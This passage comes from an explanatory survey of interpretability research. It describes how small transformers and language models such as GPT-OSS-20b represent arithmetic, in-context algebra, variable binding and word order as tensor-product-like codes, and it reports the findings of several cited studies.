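The product lets either strategy reduce the loss, but if μ is positive, only the memory strategy can bring the first term to zero. The second term penalises having a and d at once, which reflects the conflict between the two uses of the first layer. Because b and c appear in both errors, progress on one strategy also helps the other. Singh and colleagues gave d 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which makes d slower to learn. In their simulation, the in-context strategy emerged first and then faded.

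The model also predicts that the faster strategy will last if μ is zero, meaning that it is as good as the slower one in the long run. In the original task, in-context learning is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character. When the researchers put the identical drawing in the prompt, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. The model leaves out nearly all details of a transformer, but it led to a change in the training data that had the expected effect.

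### Different procedures for different prompts

A trained network can also use different procedures for different inputs. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on functions of the form z = ax + by mod 29. The prompts contained worked examples but not the values of a and b, and the test functions did not appear in training.

Suppose the hidden function is 2x + 3y and the first example is (1, 2) with the answer 8. The network can then solve (3, 6) by multiplying the example and its answer by 3, which gives 24. The researchers call this ratio matching, and it fails for (1, 3), which isn't a multiple of (1, 2). Given a second example, (0, 1) with the answer 3, the network could solve (1, 3) by adding the two examples and their answers, which gives 11. The more general method of multiplying and adding several examples is called modular regression.

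Two-layer transformers relied on ratio matching however many examples they saw. Four-layer ones used it for short prompts and modular regression for longer ones. The evidence suggests a real change of procedure, although the two methods are identical with a single example. Two examples are enough to solve every problem by regression, provided neither is a multiple of the other, yet at that length the last layer of the four-layer network still responded only to matching ratios. This evidence comes mainly from accuracy patterns and similarities between activations, and the researchers didn't identify the role of every component.

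In the same study, a general solution also faded in six-layer networks trained on 256 functions. The networks first became better at unfamiliar functions and then worse. He, Doshi and colleagues attribute this to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, although they didn't isolate the two. With 512 functions, the general solution lasted to the end of training.

### One stream for each digit

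In multi-digit addition, the division between memorised answers and a general rule is within a single problem. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It produces the answer from left to right, so it has to compute each carry before it writes the digit for the column that produces the carry.

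The network computes each answer digit one step before writing it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the third head adds the two digits in that column, ignoring carries. The second head checks whether the column to the right produces a carry or adds to exactly 9, in which case a carry from further right would pass through it. The first head checks for a carry two columns to the right. When Quirke and Barez ablated the third head, the loss on problems without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. They propose that the MLP layer looks up the final digit from the 2 × 3 × 10 combinations of results, but they didn't test this.

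The loss for each digit followed its own curve during training, and simple addition within a column improved before carrying did. The same three heads handle successive digits at successive steps, so the streams for different digits are separate in time but share weights. When the researchers ablated all the heads at one step, usually only one answer digit was wrong.

The procedure explains why the network handled sums like 45 + 55 well but was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555. In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit depends on a carry from two columns away, which the network can detect. In 445 + 555, the carry that produces the leading 1 of 1,000 starts three columns away. Although the researchers had added extra examples of long carries to the training data, the network learned a rule that works for most sums but becomes unreliable when a carry starts more than two columns away.

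### What decides between them

A network doesn't always end up with the more general solution. In modular addition, memorisation and the rule can both fit every training pair, so weight decay can favour the rule once there is enough data. For the Markov chains and the handwritten characters, memorisation gives a lower training loss and eventually replaces the more general solution, even though it fails on new chains and new labels. The outcome therefore depends on which solution the training objective favours, and performance on unfamiliar inputs matters only indirectly.

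For one solution to replace another, the two must also compete for something. In the character task, the two strategies used the first layer in incompatible ways, but neither had to displace the other from the second layer. The digit streams are unlikely to replace one another, because each answer digit contributes to the loss and no other stream can supply it. A partial solution that still helps on some inputs may survive alongside a better one, as shallow rules do in the variable-binding networks of the next section.

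It can be hard to tell from a network's answers whether it combines a rule and memorised answers on every input or uses the rule on some inputs and memory on the rest. In a semi-grokked network, both circuits affect the logits of every pair, but only the highest logit determines the answer, so the network gets some pairs right and others wrong. Its test accuracy of 83% fits either arrangement. Ablating the rule would help to distinguish them, because if the network combines both circuits, the ablation would lower the right answer's logit on every pair, including training pairs that the network could still answer from memory.

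## Algebra with symbols whose meaning changes each time

In the networks that learned modular addition and group multiplication, every token had a fixed meaning, so training could give it a permanent position, such as a point on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed this possibility by training transformers on equations in which letters stand for group elements and reassigning the letters at random for every sequence. The letter p may stand for the number 1 in one sequence and for a reflection of a triangle in the next, so a network can infer what p means only from the equations around it.

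The main network had four layers with eight attention heads each. Its vocabulary was 16 letters, the equals sign and the comma. Each training sequence contained 200 equations, called facts, from one or more groups, each with its own letters. The groups were the cyclic groups of order 3 to 10 (addition on a clock face with that many numbers) and the dihedral groups of the triangle, square and pentagon.

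### One sequence by hand

Suppose that k, p, d and m stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a clock face with four numbers. The network sees only the letters:

pp = d, pm = k, md = p, kd = d

The first fact means 1 + 1 = 2. One can answer several queries from these four facts without working out which number each letter stands for.

| Query | Answer | Rule | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| pm | k | Verbatim copying | The sequence already contains pm = k |
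| mp | k | Commutative copying | The sequence contains the same fact in reverse order |
| mk | m | Identity recognition | kd = d shows that k changes nothing |
| pd | m | Closure-based cancellation | The facts rule out every other letter |

The last rule takes two steps. The facts involving p or d contain only the letters k, p, d and m, so the answer must be one of these (the closure). In a group, combining p with two different elements never gives the same result, so pp = d and pm = k rule out d and k as answers to pd. Similarly, md = p and kd = d rule out p and d, because they have d on the right, as the query does. This leaves m, which agrees with 1 + 2 = 3.

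Cancellation fails if the facts leave more than one candidate. For the query dd, the facts rule out p and d but leave both k and m.

Todd and colleagues also considered a fifth rule, which combines facts using associativity. In ordinary arithmetic, 3 + 5 can be worked out from 4 + 1 = 5, 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 + 1 = 8, because 3 + (4 + 1) = (3 + 4) + 1.

### What the attention heads do

To locate the rules in the network, the researchers took an attention head's output from a sequence where a rule applies and inserted it into a sequence where it doesn't. They measured how much this raised the probability of the target letter. For verbatim copying, one head in the last layer raised it by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. This head attends to the answer of the matching fact and increases that letter's logit.

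The same head does the commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48. When the exact fact is missing, it copies the answer from the reversed fact, even in groups where order matters, such as the dihedral groups. On dihedral sequences with a reversed fact to copy, the letter the head promoted most was the one it attended to most 97% of the time, but it was the right answer only 32.5% of the time. When the researchers added a second version of a fact with a wrong answer, the head promoted both the right and wrong answers.

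Identity recognition requires two heads. One promotes both letters in the query, so for mk it raises the logits of m and k. The other, the copying head, attends to earlier facts such as kd = d and lowers the logit of k, which leaves m with the higher logit.

The researchers could trigger the two halves of this mechanism separately. They found a direction in the last attention layer's output that distinguishes queries containing the identity from other queries. When they added this direction to 5,000 queries without the identity, the network answered with one of the query's letters 99.2% of the time, but it gave both letters nearly equal logits. When they also added a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the network chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. With a false fact about the right letter instead, it chose the left one 79.6% of the time.

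For cancellation, one head attends mainly to the answers of facts that share the query's left letter, and another to the answers of facts that share its right letter. Both heads lower the logits of the letters they attend to. The researchers then searched the last attention layer's output for two small subspaces, one for the closure and one for the letters ruled out. Sixteen of the 1,024 dimensions were enough for each.

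The researchers tested the subspaces by combining parts of two sequences. Suppose both sequences have the closure k, p, d and m, but the first rules out k, p and d while the second rules out p, d and m. Moving the second sequence's ruled-out set into the first should change the answer from m to k. These interventions produced the predicted answer in at least about 99% of cases for either subspace, but for the ruled-out set this held only when the researchers excluded identity queries. With those included, success levelled off at about 75%, which suggests that the network solves identity queries differently.

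### How accuracy divides among the rules

Many sequences can be solved by more than one rule, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which one the network used. Todd and colleagues therefore built a set of sequences for each rule, containing the facts that rule needs. They removed exact duplicates of the query from every set except the one for verbatim copying, and also removed reversed duplicates from the sets for the last three rules. They also wrote a program for each rule, ran the programs on ordinary sequences in the order of the table, and counted how many sequences each one solved that the earlier ones had not.

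| Rule | Network's accuracy on sequences built for the rule (50 facts) | Training sequences the rule could solve | Sequences without copying the rule could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 100% | 67.9% | none |
| Commutative copying | 98% | 12.1% | none |
| Identity recognition | 99% | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 97% | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 60.2% | 3.6% | 16.9% |

The last two columns are averages over different sequence lengths. The network answered 92.4% of the training sequences correctly and 87.3% of those without copying. The five rules together cover nearly as many, and the researchers regard only the remaining two or three percentage points as unexplained.

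When copying is impossible, identity recognition and cancellation could solve 67.8% of the sequences. Even if the network solved all of these using those rules, it must have answered at least another 19.5% correctly in some other way. Associativity can account for only part of this, because the network is unreliable on sequences that require it. Some of the other correct answers may be guesses, since picking at random is right half the time when cancellation leaves two candidates.

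Associativity also seems to matter little for overall performance. Accuracy on the associative sequences ranged from about 52% to 88% among other networks with a residual stream of at least 512 numbers, but all of them answered more than 93% of the ordinary test queries correctly.

Cancellation is less exact than it appears in the table. Accuracy on the sequences built to test it rises from 57% with 5 facts to 97% with 50, but falls to 76% with 200, the length used in training. An exact cancellation rule wouldn't lose accuracy when given more facts, so the network only approximates it.

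### Parts of one solution

The mechanisms coexist in two of the senses introduced at the start. Different queries depend on different rules, but the heads also work in parallel, because the last layer adds up their outputs on every query. The mechanisms share components too, such as the copying head, which promotes letters in one mechanism and suppresses them in another.

The order in which they developed suggests that later mechanisms build on earlier ones. The network first learned where the equals signs and commas go. It then learned to favour letters from the right group and to promote both letters of the query, which was enough for about 50% accuracy on identity queries. Copying came next. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved gradually together, and Todd and colleagues suggest this is because both needed a way to lower the logits of unwanted letters. Some success with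 associativity came last. None of these skills replaced an earlier one, whereas in modular addition the general rule replaced memorisation.

The mechanisms also work in groups that the network never saw in training. Training included two of the five groups with eight elements, and the network was about as accurate on the other three.

The network did less well on structures that aren't groups. A quasigroup has a multiplication table in which every letter appears exactly once in each row and column, like a Sudoku grid without the boxes, but it needn't be associative or have an identity. Without copying, the network got at most about 50% of quasigroup queries right, but on queries where cancellation leaves a single answer, accuracy reached 100% with about 50 facts. In a magma, which can have any multiplication table, cancellation isn't valid and accuracy was close to zero. Yet the network did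 well on semigroups, which are associative but don't always obey the cancellation law.

### Symbolic or geometric?

Todd and colleagues conclude that their networks developed symbolic mechanisms instead of the geometric ones found when tokens have fixed meanings. These mechanisms are symbolic in the sense used here because they depend on a letter's position and hardly at all on which letter it is. For example, the copying head does the same thing for pm = k as for any other fact with matching letters. Networks with fixed tokens may not need such a rule, and the networks Kvinge and colleagues studied showed no sign of one for the identity element.

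The network isn't completely independent of the particular letters used. During training, the letter *a* never stood for an identity element. When the researchers later trained a probe for each letter to detect whether the network had ruled out that letter, the probe for *a* was 77% accurate, compared with 81% to 87% for the others.

The mechanisms are also geometric in the weak sense that they use directions and subspaces. But in modular addition, the geometry represents the arithmetic itself, since adding numbers amounts to adding angles. In the new network, the probe directions for different letters are mostly close to independent, so they don't place any letter next to another.

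The network could still build a new circle within each sequence, and Todd and colleagues don't report looking for one. The poor results on associativity make a complete circle unlikely. If the network had placed all the letters of a cyclic group correctly, it could answer any query by adding angles and wouldn't need particular facts to rule out the alternatives.

It is less certain that the changing letters caused the difference. Todd and colleagues' task also uses much smaller groups than most earlier tasks, and it lists many of the answers in the prompt, which favours copying. With 200 facts, about 90% of queries have an answer to copy. The networks of He, Doshi and colleagues offer a partial comparison, because the function changed from prompt to prompt but the numbers kept their meaning. Todd and colleagues note that those networks did form circles.

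Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* by testing familiar and new items in the same network. The task was to infer A > C from A > B and B > C. They first trained transformers to solve such problems step by step from relations in the prompt, then trained them further on a single fixed order of seven items.

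On the seven familiar items, the networks were more accurate when two items were further apart in the order, as expected if they used a geometric code, because distant positions on a line are easier to tell apart. On new items, accuracy fell with distance and the networks needed more reasoning steps, as expected if they followed a chain of relations. Forty human participants showed the same reversal in accuracy. The experiment shows that one network can use both strategies and that familiarity affects which one it uses. It doesn't show that new symbols alone produce step-by-step reasoning, because the researchers had explicitly trained the networks to reason in steps.

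The two strategies can also conflict. In another experiment, the researchers made one order very common in training, then gave the networks a prompt that reversed it. The networks mostly followed the familiar order without reasoning steps, but their answers shifted to the order in the prompt when they had enough steps.

### Looking up variables in a program

In the algebra task, the network never has to store a value for p. Computer programs do store values, and in Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, the task was to find the value of a variable. A short program of this type is

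k = 4, t = k, r = 7, u = t

with u as the query. The answer is 4, which takes three steps to find: u to t, t to k, and k to 4. The line r = 7 is a distractor. The actual programs had 16 such lines and required up to four steps. The letters changed their values from program to program, but the digits kept their meaning.

The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs, and its accuracy rose in stages.

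- Up to step 800, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%.
- From about step 1,200 to step 14,000, it mostly answered with the digit in the first or second line, which gave 56% accuracy. This works surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program.
- From about step 34,000, it could follow the chains, and its accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

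Training runs from six different random starts went through the same stages.

To trace the value through the network, the researchers ran each program a second time with a different digit at the start of the chain. They copied individual vectors from the second run into the first. If k = 4 becomes k = 9 and copying one vector changes the answer to 9, that vector carries the value. In the example, the value would start at the 4, move to the k in t = k, then to the t in u = t, and finally to the query. These transfers happened mainly in layers 6 to 9, and one head contributed to both the second and third steps.

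Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. In a computer, a program uses an address to find a stored value. In the network, the vector at the end of a line encodes the variable's name and value in separate subspaces. When a later line mentions the variable, the network can use the name to find the right position and copy the value from there. Swapping only the value subspace changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name subspace did so in 87%.

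This memory appears to have no central table of variables. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered the values of all the variables together in at most 9% of cases. The network seems to pass on only some of the values, although it could still hold a table in a format that linear probes can't read.

The account is also incomplete for long chains. In four-step programs, the researchers could trace the value only through the second line of the chain. The network still solved programs with up to 13 steps when the answer wasn't in the first two lines. With 12 layers, it couldn't do this at one step per layer, so it may combine several steps in a way the researchers haven't traced.

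### A shallow rule that stays

The network kept its early rule for the first line after learning to follow chains. In programs whose answer is on the first line, the digit usually goes straight to the final position in an early layer. The chain-following mechanism overrides this shortcut when the answer is elsewhere. The rule for the second line was active only early in training.

The shortcut does little harm on programs of the usual length, but it generalises poorly. In tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines, the network remained accurate when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The network therefore failed on problems that its general mechanism should have been able to solve. Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test programs had hidden this weakness.

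### Positions as pointers

A rule can also be new in every prompt. In Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, the prompt defines some letters as colours and gives an example of a function:

K = red, M = yellow, T = blue, K S M = yellow red red

The query might be M S T. In the example, S outputs the colour of the third symbol once and then the colour of the first symbol twice, so the answer is blue yellow yellow. The researchers used a small transformer with a two-layer encoder that reads the prompt and a two-layer decoder that writes the answer. It solved 94% of new problems.

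The network solves the task by matching positions. Some heads label each colour in the example's output with the position of its symbol, so yellow gets the label "third". Others label the colours according to the query, where blue is third because its symbol, T, is third. To write the first colour of the answer, the decoder looks up the label of the first colour in the example's output, which is "third", and outputs the colour with the same label in the query. The circuit doesn't need a vector that represents the function S, and probes could not identify the function from the network's activations.

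When Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of the two symbols in the query, the main output head shifted its attention to the other colour, as predicted. The network's accuracy fell only to 76%, because other heads do similar work. Removing any single head made little difference. A larger network trained on functions with up to five inputs developed a similar circuit.

The circuit works with any of the task's letters and colours, but it depends on a fixed layout. In training, the function's symbol always came second. When the researchers moved it to the front, writing S M T instead of M S T, accuracy fell to chance. Similarly, the variable-lookup network's shortcut for the first line stopped working when the programs had a different length. Changing the symbols' meaning in every sequence had forced these networks to learn rules that apply to any symbol, but nothing in training had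 similarly forced them to handle any layout.

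## Lists and sentences stored as sums of item and position pairs

The variable-lookup network stored each value at the end of a line of the program, so different values were at different positions in the sequence. A network that has to fit a whole list into one vector can't keep the items apart this way. Adding the items' vectors isn't enough, because the sum is the same whatever order the items are in. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a neural network, artificial or biological, can record which item goes with which position.

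In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation as an answer. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In the list Q M, the filler Q has the role "first" and the filler M has the role "second". In "cats chase dogs", the roles could be subject, verb and object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a matrix, the tensor product f ⊗ r, which represents the pair. The code for the whole structure is the sum over its pairs:

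f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

### Two letters in four numbers

Suppose Q is (2, 1), M is (0, 3), and the vectors for first and second place are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first entry for Q in first place is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Q in first place | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| M in second place | 0, 0 | −2.4, 1.8 |
| The list Q M (sum of the two) | 1.2, 1.6 | −1.8, 2.6 |
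| The list M Q | −1.6, 1.2 | 1, 3 |

The two lists have different matrices, whereas the plain sum of the letters would be (2, 4) for both.

To find the letter in first place, we take the dot product of each row with the first role, (0.6, 0.8). For Q M, the top row gives 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2, and the bottom row gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1. The result, (2, 1), is Q. For M Q, the same calculation gives (0, 3), which is M. This operation, called unbinding, works because the first role's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with the second role is 0, so the letter in second place adds nothing to the result.

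The roles don't have to be at right angles. If second place had the vector (1, 0) instead, we could still read first place exactly by using (0, 1.25), whose dot product is 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. Exact unbinding requires only that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Three roles in two dimensions can't meet this condition, so reading one role would also pick up some of the others, much like interference in superposition. McCoy and colleagues cite work in which unbinding was still highly accurate.

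The code is distributed, so no entry represents a single letter or place. The entry −1.8, for example, is the sum of 0.6 from Q and −2.4 from M. To change Q M into M M, we would subtract the matrix for Q in first place and add the one for M in first place, which would change all four numbers, to 0, 0, −0.6 and 4.2. The list's structure is still easy to recover, because a few multiplications and additions are enough to read or replace any item.

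A trained network stores vectors, not matrices, and nothing fixes the axes it uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow the matrix to pass through one further transformation that can resize, rotate and stretch it:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here E is the network's vector for the whole structure, W is a table of weights applied to the entries of the matrix, and b is a fixed offset.

### Fitting the code to a network

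*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test whether a network has learned such a code. The 2026 version of the method is called DISCOVER. It is easiest to apply to a network with an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers choose a role scheme, such as counting positions from the left.
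2. They describe each input as a set of filler and role pairs, and adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. They feed the formula's vectors to the original decoder without training it any further.
4. They count how often the decoder produces the entire correct output for new inputs.

This test is stricter than a probe because the formula has to supply everything the decoder needs, while a probe may detect only one of the many properties in a vector.

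The formula can also be tested. If it holds and positions are counted from the left, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. A network that had memorised an arbitrary vector for each list would not satisfy this equation.

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks, which update a single vector as they read a sequence one item at a time. They trained the networks on four tasks, using lists of up to six digits. The table gives the decoder's accuracy when it received the formula's vectors, averaged over five networks per task. Interleaving means alternating digits from the two ends of the list.

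| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Neighbouring digits | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The best way to number positions depends on the task. A network that reverses lists has to start from the end, and positions counted from the right fit it far better than those counted from the left. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a code that ignores order fits almost as well as any other.

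All of the role schemes fitted one type of network poorly. Its encoder and decoder each combined a left-to-right and a right-to-left half, and it had learned the copying task less well than the others, with an accuracy of 0.83. It may have used roles the researchers hadn't considered or a different kind of code, or it may not have learned a reliable code for order.

### Four architectures and a bottleneck

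In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the test to MLPs, recurrent networks, ordinary transformers and a "bottleneck" transformer of their own design. They trained ten networks of each type to copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters.

The bottleneck matters because an ordinary transformer has a vector for every letter. Each vector can represent a single letter with its position, so the model may not have to add several letter and position pairs together in one vector. In the bottleneck transformer, the decoder receives only the vector at the first position, so that vector must hold the whole list.

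Two-way positions, which combine an item's positions from both ends, fitted every architecture on all three tasks. The lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, and the other 11 averages were above 0.99. The order-free code failed on all three tasks but did reasonably well on networks trained instead to sort letters alphabetically. Two-way positions still fitted most of the sorting architectures better, so some information about order remained.

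The 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse in every case than the 21 roles based on two-way positions, even though a scheme with more roles has more adjustable numbers, which could give it an unfair advantage. Neighbours don't always identify a list, since A A B A A A and A A A B A A contain the same pairs of letters and neighbours. McCoy and colleagues consider this ambiguity unlikely to explain the whole difference, and such lists are rare among random letters.

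It is harder to determine which roles a network uses. The researchers choose the candidate schemes by hand, so they can miss the right one. A richer scheme can also imitate a simpler one. If a network records only positions from the left, two-way positions can still fit perfectly by giving the same vector to every role that is third from the left, for example. So the fits support the general claim that these networks store item and position pairs, but not the claim that they distinguish all 21 positions. Finding the simplest sufficient scheme would require removing distinctions until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues left for later work. An earlier version of the method learned the roles automatically, but they preferred to specify the roles so that they could test the form of the code separately.

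A good fit also leaves the exact form of the code uncertain, because several other proposals for storing structures in vectors are special cases of the formula. These include holographic reduced representations, which compress each pair into a vector of the original length.

As a further test, McCoy and colleagues edited the networks' own vectors. They subtracted the fitted contribution of one pair, such as Z in third place, and added that of another, such as U in third place. In MLPs, recurrent networks and bottleneck transformers, the output changed as predicted almost every time. The decoders therefore respond to individual pairs within the sum.

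### Full stops in large language models

The first attempts to find such codes in networks trained on real sentences had little success. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues examined four sentence encoders, and an order-free code fitted most of them nearly as well as any structured one. For one model trained to rate film reviews, classifiers gave the same answer for the formula's vectors as for the real ones 81% of the time when the formula ignored word order, and at most 83% of the time when it included order. The researchers suspected that the models could mostly solve their training tasks without using word order. One of the four, Skip-thought, didn't fit any code well.

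Current language models learn by predicting the next word, which depends much more on order. They also produce a vector for every token at every layer, so it isn't obvious which one would represent a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence.

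They studied seven openly available models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate decoder for each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. The decoders perfectly reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They typically got more than 85% of noun lists and more than 50% of complicated sentences right, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

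The researchers then replaced the full stop's vector with the one computed by the formula. With subject, verb and object as roles, the decoders remained perfectly accurate on the simple sentences. For noun lists, two-way positions worked about as well as the real vectors. A scheme that identified each noun by the one before it did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the two-way scheme had only 12.

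For complicated sentences, two-way positions also worked much better than grammatical roles. This might have been because the decoder had to output the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce the sentence's grammatical tree instead. Two-way positions still worked best. The vectors at the full stops therefore seem to encode mainly word order, from which a decoder can derive the grammar.

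These results show what a newly trained decoder can extract from the full stop's vector. The language model itself may not use the vector this way.

### Replacing a model's record of the question

To test whether a language model uses such a code, McCoy and colleagues replaced nearly all of its information about a question and let the model answer. They did this only for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the experiments took more than 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. There were six tasks:

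- arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3;
- syllogisms;
- predicting the output of short Python programs;
- turning active sentences into passive ones;
- changing sentences from the past to the present tense;
- turning statements into yes/no questions.

The instructions and worked examples were the same in every prompt, so the researchers left their vectors unchanged. In the part that varied, they replaced every token's vector at each of the model's 25 layers with one computed from the formula. The model then generated its answer from the replacements.

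The most successful scheme used roles specific to each task, such as "subject noun" or "second letter in the list x". It also assumed that each token's vector holds all the tokens so far. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", each with a role that depends on its own position and that of "helped". With this scheme, the model's accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below its normal level, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token's vector held only that token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several pieces of information.

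There were more task-specific roles than two-way positions in five of the six tasks, which may have helped the task-specific roles. In syllogisms, however, they did better even though there were fewer of them (1,772 against 1,956).

This experiment shows more about how the model stores the question than about how it finds the answer. For the question 7 + −6 × 3, each term of the formula contains only one number, so no term can hold the product of −6 and 3. The model still has to calculate that product from the replaced vectors, using its own weights. It could therefore use a pair-based code for the numbers in the question and a different code, such as waves, for the calculation.

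### Moving a word without changing the text

McCoy and colleagues also edited individual pairs in GPT-OSS's own vectors. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, with an average success rate of 0.903. The table lists some of these kinds.

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
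| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

For example, changing 3 to 8 inside the vectors for −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving "polite" inside the vectors for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model process the sentence as if the economists were polite. The prompt stays the same in both cases.

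Each edit changed the vectors of all later tokens that should contain the edited item. Editing only the item's own token worked almost as well for replacing one item with another, but much less often for moving an item. The model appears to store an item's identity mostly at that item's token and to spread information about its role over several tokens.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether moving an adjective only means changing its place in the word order. They compared two edits that each moved "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the edit moves the adjective from a phrase describing the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the edit moves it from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only word order mattered, each edit should work in both sentences.

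Such edits succeeded at least 94% of the time in the right sentence. In the wrong sentence, they succeeded at most 7% of the time for sentences with prepositional phrases, as these have, and up to 61% of the time for sentences with relative clauses. The code at individual words therefore reflects grammar as well as order, unlike the code at full stops. The results for relative clauses suggest that the two aren't completely separate.

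### Pairs left out of the fit

A network could also preserve order by adding up unrelated vectors for each pair, such as one for "Q in first place" and another for "Q in second place", instead of combining filler and role vectors. With 26 letters and 21 two-way positions, it would need 546 vectors instead of 47. The formula can imitate such a code if its filler and role vectors are long enough. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building an encoder with a random vector for every pair and finding that the formula fitted its codes well.

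To distinguish the two codes, the researchers left some pairs out when fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in other places but never in third place. The formula should be able to predict the missing pairs if the network builds pairs from shared parts, but not if every pair has an unrelated vector. As expected, the predictions failed for the encoder with random vectors and succeeded for an encoder that the researchers had built as a tensor product representation.

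They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the data used to fit the formula never had A, C or D in these positions. The baseline assumes that the decoder gets M, Q and W right and arranges A, C and D at random in the three remaining positions. There are 3! = 6 possible arrangements, so it gets the whole list right one time in six. For n unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. With a single unseen pair the baseline is 1, so the test is uninformative because no result can beat it.

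When lists contained several unseen pairs, the letter networks were well above this baseline on average, except for ordinary transformers that interleaved lists. The full-stop vectors of all seven language models were also above it, apart from some at the first layer. GPT-OSS was above it on five of its six tasks.

Arithmetic was the exception. In preliminary tests with two unseen pairs, the decoder was right 43% of the time, below the 50% baseline. The reason isn't clear, but the model may combine numbers with their positions in a way that the formula doesn't capture. The successful edits in arithmetic used only pairs that had been used to fit the formula, so they don't rule out that the model has a separate vector for each pair.

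The test also required a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, against a baseline of less than 0.01. The penalty helps the formula find shared parts, but it would be unlikely to produce such accurate predictions if the network's vectors had no shared parts.

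### Approximate symbols

For complicated sentences, the decoders did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors but only 71% from the real ones, even though it had trained only on real vectors.

The formula has an advantage because it takes the correct words and positions directly from the sentence and always combines them in the same way. The model's vectors follow this pattern only roughly, and the deviations differ from sentence to sentence. During training, the decoder learned to rely on the common pattern, so it does better on the formula's vectors, which have no deviations.

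McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence for limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbol systems. They argue that the structure must be present in the real vectors, because the decoder learned to use it, but that it must be inexact, because cleaning it up helps. They also point out that edits to GPT-OSS succeeded only about 90% of the time, whereas in an exact symbol system they would always succeed.

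The argument from edits is weaker because an edit can fail even if the network's code is exact. The formula's estimate of a pair may be inaccurate, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong roles. The comparison of 0.71 with 0.96 avoids this problem, since a poor estimate would make the idealised vectors harder to read.

Even so, the comparison supports only part of limitivism. It indicates that the structure is approximate, but not that it becomes more exact as the network approaches some limit. One could test that by measuring the deviations as a network trains for longer or grows larger. McCoy and colleagues suspect the deviations are more than noise and may be useful, for example in handling the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

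The results are harder to reconcile with eliminativism, because the edits change behaviour as the symbolic description predicts. However, a short program could solve every task in the study exactly, so an eliminativist could object that networks may work differently on ordinary language, for which no such program exists.

### Building the code and using it on new combinations

DISCOVER describes the vectors a network produces, but not how the network produces them. Most networks have no operation that multiplies a filler by a role, so they must produce these vectors another way.

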